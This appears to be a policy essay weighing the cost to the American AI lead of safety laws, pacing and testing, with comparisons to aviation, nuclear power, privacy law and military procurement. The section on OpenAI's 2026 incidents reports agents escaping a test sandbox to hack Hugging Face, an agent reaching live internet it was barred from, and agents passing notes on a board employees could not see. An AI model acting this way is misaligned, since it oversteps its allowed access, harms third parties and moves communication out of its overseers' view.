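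Judging by release dates, Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. Alexander's 2% would use up at most about 4% of that lead. Reserving a quarter of all computing power for safety research would use up between a fifth and a half of the lead, which would be a serious sacrifice if only one country adopted the rule.

The delays in the table do not grow from year to year. In both 2027 and 2030, a developer that always pays 2% more for training is 8 days behind where it would otherwise have been.

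### What the percentages leave out

Rohit Krishnan accepts most of Alexander's points but not his conclusion. In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he argues that a company cannot calculate the cost of safety work separately from everything else it does. Extra approvals slow the cycle in which engineers try something, see what happens and try again, an effect he calls "coordination friction". Facebook has about 2,000 legal staff among 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, and Krishnan thinks they slow the business by much more than 2.5%.

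This objection is partly unfair to Alexander, who had already multiplied the direct cost by ten to allow for complexity and delay. Facebook's lawyers also deal with far more than one safety law, and Krishnan grants that they may prevent enough trouble to justify the strain. But the tenfold allowance is a guess, and friction could do damage that the table omits. If friction makes every step of development take 5% longer, a developer is 17 days behind after one year, 35 after two and 52 after three. If AI systems are also speeding up the development of their successors, each day lost may matter more than the one before.

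Krishnan does not estimate how much friction SB 53 or the RAISE Act would cause. He writes that most of the rules under discussion do not yet seem likely to turn America into "the Brussels of AI". The two men therefore disagree less about current laws than about what might follow them.

Krishnan also wonders whether brilliant young researchers will want to work under more compliance requirements. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that many recruits joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and neither gives figures.

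Legal uncertainty can also slow developers, and estimates of working hours don't include this delay. A company that does not know what the law allows may hold back a harmless product. For example, an earlier version of the RAISE Act would have stopped developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The AI Alliance, which speaks for open-source developers, objected that developers could not predict or control what other people did with their models, and so could not know what they might be liable for.

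### Whether small rules grow

Krishnan's larger fear is that rules, once adopted, will grow and not be cut back. He expects sensible AI rules to expand as financial regulation did after 2008 and aviation security did after 2001.

The history of the state laws gives this fear some support. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. SB 53 then passed without the earlier bill's annual outside audits, 72-hour deadline for incident reports or requirement to be able to shut a model down completely, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Critics had called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York has since adopted the 72-hour deadline, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028.

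But legislators in New York and the EU have also scaled back rules in response to complaints about cost. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, complained that the RAISE Act as drafted imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The European Commission has extended simplified paperwork from small firms to somewhat larger ones.

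Whether many small rules add up to a large delay depends on how small they are. At 2.5-fold annual growth, ten measures that each add 1% to the cost of training would cause a delay of about 40 days. Ten that each add 10% would multiply the cost by 2.6 and cause a delay of more than a year, longer than the present lead. The delays from separate rules don't necessarily add up in full, though, because the same work can often satisfy several laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found the same four requirements across state and international rules: to write a safety framework, publish it, assess dangerous capabilities and take steps to reduce the risk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* predicts that the New York amendment will make it somewhat easier to comply in several states.

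A stricter future rule might still be cheap for the developers. California's Legislative Analyst's Office (January 2026) estimated that a proposed state commission to oversee frontier AI companies would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, with fees and penalties covering most of it. The office could not predict whether companies would change their research plans in response, which is the effect that matters for the lead.

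Chinese developers would not lose this time. Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) notes that the state has no practical way to enforce its law against a Chinese developer with no presence in America, and raises the question of whether the law puts American developers at a disadvantage. It does, but the disadvantage is only a few days.

### Rules on people who use AI

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that rules on the use of AI can be just as onerous as rules on models, and often much more so. A law on use may bind every employer, school and hospital, rather than the handful of rich companies covered by a law on frontier models. Many politicians would prefer to regulate harmful uses and leave developers alone, which sounds like the lighter option.

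Estimated compliance costs vary widely between rules. California state economists put the first-year cost of new privacy rules at $835 million for automated decisions and $207 million for risk assessments, spread over tens of thousands of businesses. The Biden administration's reporting rule for advanced models would have taken about 5,000 hours in all, or $740,000 at a consultant's rate. AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* cites a state analysis that found the bill, AB 1018, could cost government agencies alone hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

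These rules fit premise 3 better than SB 53 does. Alexander believes that China cannot soon match American chips or models, and that it hopes to win by using AI in factories, schools and drones. If so, rules that discourage ordinary organizations from using AI hurt America most. His example is the Colorado AI Act of 2024, which required institutions that use AI for decisions about people to assess it every year for discrimination and to offer appeals. Such laws do little to stop a model from helping to build a weapon or escaping its developer's control, so evidence that they are expensive is a poor reason to oppose testing for those dangers.

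### Compared with selling chips

A government that worries about losing a few days of its lead should worry far more about chip exports. Alexander cites an Institute for Progress projection of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, America would add 31 times as much as China. If smuggling continued at its usual rate, the ratio would fall to 10, and if America allowed the advanced chip sales then under discussion, it would fall to about 2.

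A fall from 10 to 2 would equal a loss of 21 months at 2.5-fold growth, or about seven and a half months on the other scale. Either way, that is about 80 times the loss from a 2% rise in training costs. The comparison is rough because the projection covers only the chips each country adds in one year, and the total gap would close more slowly.

Alexander accuses some opponents of safety rules, especially Sacks, of inconsistency. He cites New York Times reporting that Sacks disliked a Biden rule controlling chip sales worldwide and questioned the Washington consensus that such sales were bad for America. Krishnan, who disagrees with Alexander about regulation, concedes that there is "a lot of motivated reasoning" on this side and thinks chip embargoes are probably good.

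People who favour selling American chips to China reply that Chinese companies have less reason to develop their own chips if they can buy American ones, and that Chinese engineers learn to do more with less computing power when chips are scarce. Alexander answers that China is determined to make its own chips whatever America sells, and that Chinese models use computing power no more efficiently than American ones.

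Someone who sincerely expects chip sales to preserve the American lead can oppose safety rules without contradiction, and even a contradiction would not make premise 3 false. But supporters of sales accept a large and immediate loss of advantage in return for a gain that depends on how Chinese industry responds, so they cannot easily say that the lead is too valuable to give up eight days of it for testing. Amodei's position is more consistent on this point. He supports three bills to tighten chip controls alongside his proposals for safety law, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

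### What real pacing costs

Amodei's proposals also include measures meant to take time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough. He hoped that pacing would allow "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. That is roughly 45 to 90 times the 8 days that Alexander's 2% would take. Gan's common rule was more drastic, stretching an 18-month race to 69 months.

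Companies have slowed development only briefly. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment. Six weeks is about what a developer would lose by giving a tenth of its computing power to safety research at 2.5-fold annual growth. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks earlier in the year, which *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez) calls "an expensive decision".

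Neither company has offered to go much further alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's October filing for its stock market listing as a clear statement that pacing had to cover the whole industry. In the same filing, Anthropic claimed that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve recursive self-improvement.

If America slowed AI development for a year, its lead over China would not necessarily shrink by a year. Chinese laboratories train on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation, and copy methods that American laboratories have already proved, so they have less to copy when American laboratories advance more slowly. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories would be 13 or 14 months behind, instead of six or seven, if they could not follow American ones closely. It concludes that limits on computing power or on automated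 research would take away "a chunk of the US lead", but probably not all of it.

Tests that delay release may reduce the lead even less. If American laboratories held each new model back for six months, Chinese laboratories would have to wait about six months longer to distil it, and the gap between the two might hardly change. This depends on distillation continuing to work. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If those defences hold, delaying a release would slow Chinese laboratories less, so America would lose more of its lead in models that people can use.

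Pacing AI development postpones the benefits of the next models, even if no rival gains by it. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan give new cures and abundant robotic labour as examples of these benefits, and write that slowing AI "should not be taken lightly". They are unsure whether pacing would be worth it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues at the Institute for Progress recommend steps that would have few downsides if the danger turned out to be small, such as giving the government a better view of automated AI research. They would steer companies away from the riskiest research only if automation passed a threshold that made severe harm likely. A legislator could likewise vote for incident reports that take a few days before deciding whether pacing is worth a year's delay.

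## How safety rules can support speed

Scott Alexander estimates that current safety laws add 1% or 2% to training costs, but this counts only the time the laws take. He argues in Astral Codex Ten that they may also save time, and that it is too early to know whether their net effect on the American lead is positive or negative.

People who say that safety and speed go together may mean that the two are compatible, because a safety measure takes so little time that a developer hardly slows down. Or they may make the stronger claim that speed requires safety, because a developer who neglects safety will eventually have to stop. If the two are compatible, *T*, the months of lead lost to a measure, is small in the inequality *T* × *V* > *B*. If a measure saves more time than it takes, *T* is negative and the left side cannot exceed the right. Even someone who thinks AI catastrophe is a hoax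 would then have a reason to keep the measure.

### Products that people can rely on

Language models are a clear case of progress that depended on safety work. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), but it often failed to do what users asked. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had people compare a model's answers and trained it toward the ones they preferred, using a technique that alignment researchers had helped develop. People preferred the answers of a version with only 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

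No law required this work, but OpenAI gained by doing it because customers could tell the difference. The market does little to reward precautions that customers can't see, such as monitoring unreleased models. People also use products they don't trust. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 report with KPMG and found that 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it.

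A visible accident can set a company back. In August 2023 California let two robotaxi companies, Cruise and Waymo, charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. That October a Cruise car hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the company had also misrepresented safety information, and Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. General Motors, its owner, gave up on robotaxis in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. Waymo kept its permits and by April 2025 was providing 250,000 paid rides a week. Cruise never regained its August 2023 position, though the accident may not have been the only cause, since the company was also expensive to run.

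### What OpenAI's accidents cost in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well some of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with many of their usual safeguards switched off. AI agents in the test escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the legal complaint summarized in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

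OpenAI then lost working time in several ways, some of which it described in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). That month it paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for good results.

| Start | What OpenAI stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| July | Research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Until staff had cleared each kind of work |
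| By August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| By August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on August 18 |
| September 20 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |

The September pause followed a separate incident. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that an agent in training reached a public chatbot service although it was supposed to have no live internet access, and that OpenAI abandoned that model's training. OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on September 28. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). That delay came from a test that worked, so it counts as a result of precaution, not of the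 July accident.

The two dated pauses add up to 25 days. At 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power, a developer would lose the same time if its training costs rose by about 6.5%, three times Alexander's allowance for safety laws. This estimate could be too high, because smaller training runs and work on existing products continued during the August pause, or too low, because the largest run was idle for longer than two weeks. The American lead shrank by less than 25 days, if it shrank at all, because OpenAI's American competitors did not pause with it.

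The July accident also can't explain all of the lost time. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI called its new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The company had also found that Astra, a model not involved in the attack, might be dangerously good at hacking, and its own policy committed it to pausing at that point.

Earlier monitoring might have saved OpenAI time overall. The company estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches. If that activity accounted for a quarter of what the company spends on training, costs would rise by 5%, which means a delay of about 19 days. That is not much less than the 25 days of pauses. But OpenAI now pays for the monitoring anyway. If it had started in January, its spring models might have come out up to 19 days later,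 but by the autumn the monitoring would have put it no further behind than it has now. Any pause that the monitoring prevented would therefore have saved time.

Earlier monitoring would probably have prevented some of the interruptions. Before July, OpenAI had applied this kind of monitoring mainly to the work it considered riskiest. Forlini reports that its agents had been leaving one another notes for months on a message board that employees did not know about. Hugging Face's chief executive called close attention to agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring". But the September incident happened after OpenAI had tightened its controls, so starting earlier would not have guaranteed a year without interruptions.

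The sums are small by the standards of the industry. Experts told Forlini that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing power to investigate the July attack, less than the $25 million that Alexander allowed for a year of safety testing. OpenAI wrote that the engineering work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total.

The attack may cost OpenAI more in court. On November 16 California sued the company for unfair business practices and for creating a public nuisance. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development before safety, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control but disclosed only 27 to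 the public. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single out one company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The state also wants the company to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and to obey court orders on its conduct. An order that restricted testing could take far more time than the pauses did. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) objects that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. In economic terms, the suit is an attempt to make the developer bear a cost that fell on others, and so give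 it an incentive to be careful that its customers do not provide.

Precautions can delay work for longer than accidents do. Anthropic's planned delay of at least six weeks is longer than OpenAI's two pauses combined, and Anthropic said it made the decision independently of any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). With a planned delay, however, managers can move staff and chips to other work in advance. InfoCom also summarizes OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that pausing had put the company at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories kept comparable standards. They proposed shared standards so that careful companies would not fall behind, an interest in common rules that economic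 models predict.

### Protecting models from theft

Security measures can protect a lead even if no accident happens. Alexander points out that a data center that an AI system cannot hack its way out of is also harder for Chinese spies to hack into. A spy would want a model's weights, the parameters that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the finished model without paying to train it.

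Suppose a theft would wipe out a seven-month lead. A security rule that delays work by 8 days would make up for that delay, on average, if it lowered the chance of such a theft by about 4 percentage points. The loss might be smaller, because the thief would still lack the chips and staff to train the next model. If theft wiped out half the lead, the rule would have to lower the chance by about 8 points.

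The strictest existing AI cybersecurity rule, according to Alexander, is in California's SB 53. It requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased weights but sets no minimum level of protection. Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND concluded in 2024 that developers could not yet defend their weights against the most capable states and would need government help to do so. Protecting weights also does not prevent distillation, which requires only a model's answers.

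Stronger security slows the developer too. When OpenAI raised its standards in August, a significant number of its research workloads stayed paused until engineers had moved them to better protected systems. Even so, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require developers, the companies that host models and the organizations that use them to secure the systems they control.

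Chips that report their location could do more for the American lead than any of this. Safety advocates want them so that inspectors could verify compliance with a future international pause, but the chips would also make smuggling easier to catch. By the rough projection of new computing power that Alexander cites, ending smuggling altogether would add about 15 months to the lead at 2.5-fold annual growth, or about five months if a 16-fold advantage in computing power equals a 13-month lead. Location reports would not stop every smuggler, but even a tenth of either benefit would exceed the 8 days or less lost to Alexander's 2%.

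### Small rules before a disaster

Alexander's last argument is that governments overreact after a catastrophe. He fears that even a modest AI disaster, such as a biological attack that sickened a handful of people, could affect the AI industry as the September 11 attacks affected aviation. Suppose harsh rules after a disaster would delay developers by a year. Modest rules that delayed them by 8 days and halved the chance of a disaster would then save time on average if that chance was originally above about 4%.

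Rohit Krishnan uses similar history to warn that small rules grow into larger ones. In both of his examples, finance and aviation security, the rules grew after a disaster, which supports Alexander's argument at least as well. But banks and airports already had rules, and those rules neither prevented the disaster nor softened the response. This is a problem for Alexander's argument, because modest rules protect against harsh ones only if they work.

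Even then, an accident abroad can undo the benefit. Since 1938, American law had required companies to show that new drugs were safe. Around 1960, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, used that law to keep thalidomide off the American market while it was causing severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. The disaster still led Congress to tighten the law in 1962 and require proof that drugs worked. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman calculated that the number of new drugs had fallen from about 41 a year to 16, and blamed the new law. Critics answered that the decline had begun earlier and that other countries had seen one too. An AI accident in China could likewise lead to stricter rules in America, which gives America a selfish reason to want Chinese developers to be careful.

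A Harvard economist argues in Business Standard that regulators will make mistakes, but a government can correct an overly strict rule more easily than it can undo the results of rushing, which may be irreversible. This is true of extinction. The argument is weaker for lesser dangers, because the history of nuclear power suggests that governments can take decades to correct strict rules.

### Aircraft and reactors

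Leaders of the young American aviation industry urged Congress to pass the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which introduced federal licences for pilots and aircraft. They believed that flying would never become a large business while people thought it reckless. American airlines carried about 6,000 passengers in 1926 and 173,000 in 1929. The law does not explain all of this growth, since Charles Lindbergh's Atlantic flight and government airmail contracts also had a lot to do with it.

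Aviation's long record shows at least that safety rules are compatible with rapid growth. Arnold Barnett of MIT has calculated that a passenger's risk of death fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Airlines carried about 310 million passengers worldwide in 1970 and 4.5 billion in 2019. Congress abolished federal control of fares and routes in 1978 but kept the safety rules, and American flying continued to get cheaper and safer. A government can remove rules that hold an industry back while keeping the ones that prevent crashes.

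Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when a company hurries to keep up with a rival. Boeing launched the aircraft in 2011 after Airbus began winning large orders for a more efficient competitor. It wanted to spare airlines the expense of retraining pilots in simulators, and promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if such training proved necessary. Two MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people, after flight software that pilots knew little about pushed the planes' noses down. American regulators grounded the model for 20 months. Boeing delivered 806 aircraft in 2018 to Airbus's 800, but only 380 in 2019 to Airbus's 863.

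Nuclear power is harder to interpret. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation, but the plant's other reactor, which was undamaged and already shut down for refuelling, did not run again until October 1985. Utilities cancelled dozens of planned reactors in the following years, and regulators did not approve construction of a new reactor until 2012. This suggests that an accident can stop a whole industry, including companies that had nothing to do with it.

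But the industry was in trouble before the accident. Orders for American reactors had dropped from around 40 in 1973 to four in 1975, as demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected and construction costs rose. New safety requirements contributed to those costs both before and after 1979. Builders sometimes had to redo finished work because the rules had changed. In South Korea, where builders repeated similar designs under more stable conditions, costs fell over time, according to figures that Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published in 2016. The figures came from the Korean industry, so they deserve some caution.

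The American reactors that stayed open became more productive. Within a year of the Three Mile Island accident, the utilities set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, because each now knew that another company's mistake could shut down its own. American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% in 2002. Part of the improvement came from fewer breakdowns, and part came from changes in ownership and management.

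OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* warns against taking the comparison with these industries too far. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI wants structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but it doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Each more capable model behaves in new and complex ways, so reviewers know much less about what to look for than aircraft inspectors do.

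### What studies of regulation find

In 1991 the Harvard economist Michael Porter proposed that well-designed environmental rules could make companies more competitive by pushing managers to find waste and better methods they had overlooked. Economists have since split this idea, known as the Porter hypothesis, into several claims. The weak version is that rules lead companies to innovate in ways that help them comply. The strong version is that companies gain more from these innovations than they spend on compliance. A third version is that rules which set a goal and leave the method open produce more innovation than rules which prescribe a method.

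Sceptics of the strong form asked why profit-seeking companies would need a regulator to show them profitable investments. Porter's defenders answered that managers miss opportunities, and that a company may avoid an investment that its competitors could copy for free.

Reviews mostly support the weak form. Stefan Ambec and colleagues concluded in 2013 that the evidence was fairly clear for the weak form but mixed for the strong form. In 2017 Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that environmental rules encouraged cleaner technology and only modestly harmed competitiveness, but that the innovation did not seem to cover the regulated companies' costs. Mark Cohen and Adeline Tubb combined 103 studies in 2018 and found that the effect on competitiveness was most often too small to distinguish from zero, and that gains were more likely for whole countries or regions than for individual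 companies.

OpenAI's actions in the autumn of 2026 look like the weak form, except that accidents and public pressure took the place of regulation. The company built a control system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It also conceded that its new safety steps would slow releases, though they would let it proceed with more confidence, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. These steps are innovations in safety, but they don't prove that the benefits of such innovation make up for the delays.

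*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law professor's essay against sacrificing regulation for speed, makes the stronger claim that environmental standards did not kill the car industry but "created Tesla and BYD". Tesla did benefit. In 2020, its first profitable year, it earned $1.58 billion by selling regulatory credits to carmakers that had not met their clean-car targets, more than twice its net profit of $721 million. But that money came from the other carmakers, so the rules sped up electric cars by making the older business less profitable. This is evidence that rules can steer an industry, but weaker evidence that they speed up every company in it.

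Abiri also cites research on Britain's regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which financial start-ups test products under a regulator's supervision. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that companies that entered it raised about 15% more capital. A sandbox gives start-ups prompt answers and sometimes relaxes rules for them. Investors seem to value knowing where a company stands with its regulator, but this is little evidence of how strict the rules should be.

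European privacy law provides the best evidence on the other side. The General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018 and covered almost every business that handled Europeans' personal data. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and estimated that the law drove out about a third of them and cut the arrival of new ones by about half. They estimated that users lost about a third of the benefit they got from apps, not counting any benefit from better privacy. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers just after the law took effect, and that Google's share of that business grew.

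The law hurt small developers most because they often had no lawyer and little revenue but had to meet much the same legal duties as large companies. In this respect it is much closer to the Colorado AI Act, which also binds small organizations, than to SB 53, which reserves its stricter duties for the largest developers. The harm to small developers is a strong reason not to extend frontier safety duties to start-ups.

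### When standards rise together

In his 1995 book *Trading Up*, the political scientist David Vogel contrasted the race to the bottom, also called the Delaware effect after the contest for company charters, with a "California effect", in which a large and demanding market raises standards elsewhere. Federal law let California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country, and from 1977 it let other states copy them. Carmakers could not give up so many customers, so they built cleaner cars. In 1990 Congress brought national limits closer to California's. German manufacturers that already made cleaner cars for America had less to fear from strict rules in Europe, and supported them.

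China has also followed foreign rules where they served its own aims, such as cleaner air in its cities and exports to richer countries. It modelled its car exhaust limits on European ones, and its 2021 law on personal information borrows heavily from the European privacy law, though it leaves the state much freer to collect data.

American AI law has begun to follow the same pattern, with New York moving its RAISE Act closer to California's SB 53. Whether the effect reaches Chinese companies depends on the type of rule. A Chinese company that wants American customers may accept a test of the product it sells them. It has no such reason to let outsiders supervise training in its laboratory, and a company that lets anyone download its model for free does not need to operate in California at all. The effect also depends on federal politics. In June 2025 Trump signed resolutions to cancel California's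 permission for its newest car rules, and his administration has also tried to discourage state AI laws.

### When rules help and when they only slow

A safety rule is most likely to save time when an accident at one company would halt work at others, as happened after Three Mile Island. Each company has too little reason to prevent such an accident, because it would bear only part of the loss. Requirements to monitor agents inside the laboratory and to protect model weights fit this description, since customers see neither and a failure may damage the whole industry. A rule that requires companies to do what their customers already pay for mostly adds paperwork.

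The design of a rule also affects how much it slows developers. They can plan around a stable requirement, and they can meet it more cheaply if the law specifies the danger and lets them choose the method, since methods may be quite different next year. They lose the most time when requirements change halfway through a project, when a company of five people has the same duties as one of five thousand, or when a regulator can hold a finished model with no deadline. A release review with a 30-day limit delays a model by at most 30 days, but without a limit it could delay the model until the next one is ready.

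## Speed and reliability in military AI

In a strategy memo of January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered American forces to have each new AI model in use within 30 days of its public release (Department of War, 2026). The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. Hegseth applies premises 3 and 4 to war, where people can die because a system arrives late or because it makes a mistake.

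### What the memo orders

Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which speed wins, and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define imperfect alignment. Later in the memo he rejects models with ideological "tuning" and models whose makers restrict lawful military uses, so he may partly have meant chatbots that refuse requests. But the phrase also covers a targeting system that picks out the wrong vehicle, and trading reliability for speed looks much worse in that case.

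He is just as unclear about testing. He tells officials to eliminate "blockers to" a list of activities that includes data sharing, test and evaluation, and hiring. Read literally, this means removing obstacles to testing, which would make testing faster. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that test and evaluation is one of the blockers. A speech he gave at SpaceX that month did not clarify this. Lopez quotes him in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* as saying that barriers to testing, among other things, now count as operational risks, and that "we are blowing up these barriers".

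Under other, plainer orders, a Barrier Removal Board meets every month and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. It cannot waive the realistic testing that Congress requires before full production of the largest weapons programmes, but many AI projects fall outside that law. The Pentagon's chief AI office must measure how fast new systems reach users, how much people use them and what effect they have on missions. Future funding depends mainly on use and mission effect. Hegseth set no target for error rates. A system that fails often should score badly on mission effect, but only if somebody notices and records the failures.

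### The case for speed

The Patriot air defence system's record in the 1991 Gulf War is one of the best arguments for Hegseth's view. The Patriot's clock drifted further the longer the system ran, until it was looking for incoming missiles in the wrong part of the sky. Israeli users reported the problem on February 11, and American programmers had corrected the software by February 16. On February 25 an Iraqi Scud missile killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, where the Patriot battery was still running the old version. The corrected version arrived the next day. Congress's auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reconstructed these dates in 1992.

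Buying equipment too slowly also gets troops killed. In February 2005 Marine commanders in Iraq urgently requested 1,169 vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs. The Pentagon did not make such vehicles its top purchasing priority until May 2007, and roadside bombs killed hundreds of Americans in the meantime. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan later questioned whether the heaviest vehicles saved more lives than cheaper armoured ones, so the number of deaths the delay caused is disputed. But testing did not cause the delay. Once the Pentagon decided to hurry, it tested the vehicles while manufacturers were building them.

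War can also change too fast for long tests. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur artillery shells, which steer by satellite signals, were about 70% effective when Ukraine first used them. Six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming, they were 6% effective. A two-year test would have measured the shells against jamming that Russia no longer used. Drones, which soldiers can modify between attacks, now cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

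### How long a test is worth waiting for

In *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, Abou-Elias and Hartung object that Hegseth measures success by how fast the military adopts AI, not by how reliable it is. They recall that in 1991 the Pentagon and its contractors claimed that laser-guided bombs destroyed one target per bomb. GAO later calculated that destroying each target had taken an average of 11 tons of guided munitions and 44 tons of unguided ones. If a new weapon often fails, having it a year before China does may be worth very little.

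How long to wait for a test depends on how quickly soldiers would find the faults without it. Suppose a fault takes away a share *q* of a weapon's value, and field use would need *F* months to expose and fix it. Fielding the weapon at once then wastes the equivalent of *q* × *F* months of full use. A test that finds and fixes the fault in *D* months wastes *D*. Testing first is better when

*D* < *q* × *F*.

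If a fault halves a drone's value and users would fix the fault within two weeks, a test is worth waiting for only if it takes less than a week. If they would need 21 months, even a ten-month test is worth waiting for.

The calculation supports Hegseth's argument where soldiers get quick, clear feedback and a failure wastes only a shot. During the Second World War, the US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance required only a 50% success rate before starting production of the proximity fuze, which sets off a shell close to an aircraft (Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective*). That was sensible because gunners fired so many shells that a dud mattered little. But when a failure kills a friendly pilot or a family in the next house, *q* can exceed 1, which means the weapon is worse than no weapon.

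### The Mark 14 torpedo

The same Bureau of Ordnance produced the Mark 14 torpedo, the standard example of a barely tested weapon. Its development began in 1922, and American submarines went to war with it in December 1941. The torpedo was supposed to pass beneath a ship, where a secret magnetic exploder would detect the steel hull and set off the warhead under the keel.

The only live test of the exploder's design took place on 26 May 1926, according to World War II Database's *Mark XIV Torpedo file photo*. The Navy fired two torpedoes at an old submarine off Rhode Island. One blew it in two and the other passed underneath without exploding. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success in two shots is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 1% to 99%.

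Cox (2017) explains in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* that the Navy never fired a production torpedo at a real target before the war, because each one cost about $160,000 in today's money and factories could not make enough of them. In exercises, the Navy left out the explosive, replaced the magnetic sensor with a camera, and aimed the torpedoes to run under the target. Testers recorded a success if a torpedo did so, even though it lacked the parts that would later fail.

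| Fault | What exposed it | When the Navy acted |
|---|---|---|
| Ran about 10 feet too deep | Test shots into a net, June 1942 | August 1942 |
| Magnetic exploder went off too early or not at all | Captains' reports and decoded Japanese messages | June 1943 |
| Contact exploder failed on square hits | Duds in combat, then drop tests and shots at a cliff | September 1943 |

The Mark XIV torpedo's faults masked one another. When captains corrected for the depth error, more torpedoes exploded early. On 9 April 1943 the submarine Tunney fired ten at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range, and seven exploded before reaching their targets. After the Navy switched off the magnetic exploders, the contact exploder proved faulty too. In July the submarine Tinosa fired eleven duds under near-perfect conditions, according to Defense Media Network. The last of the three fixes came 21 months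 after Pearl Harbor, according to *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011).

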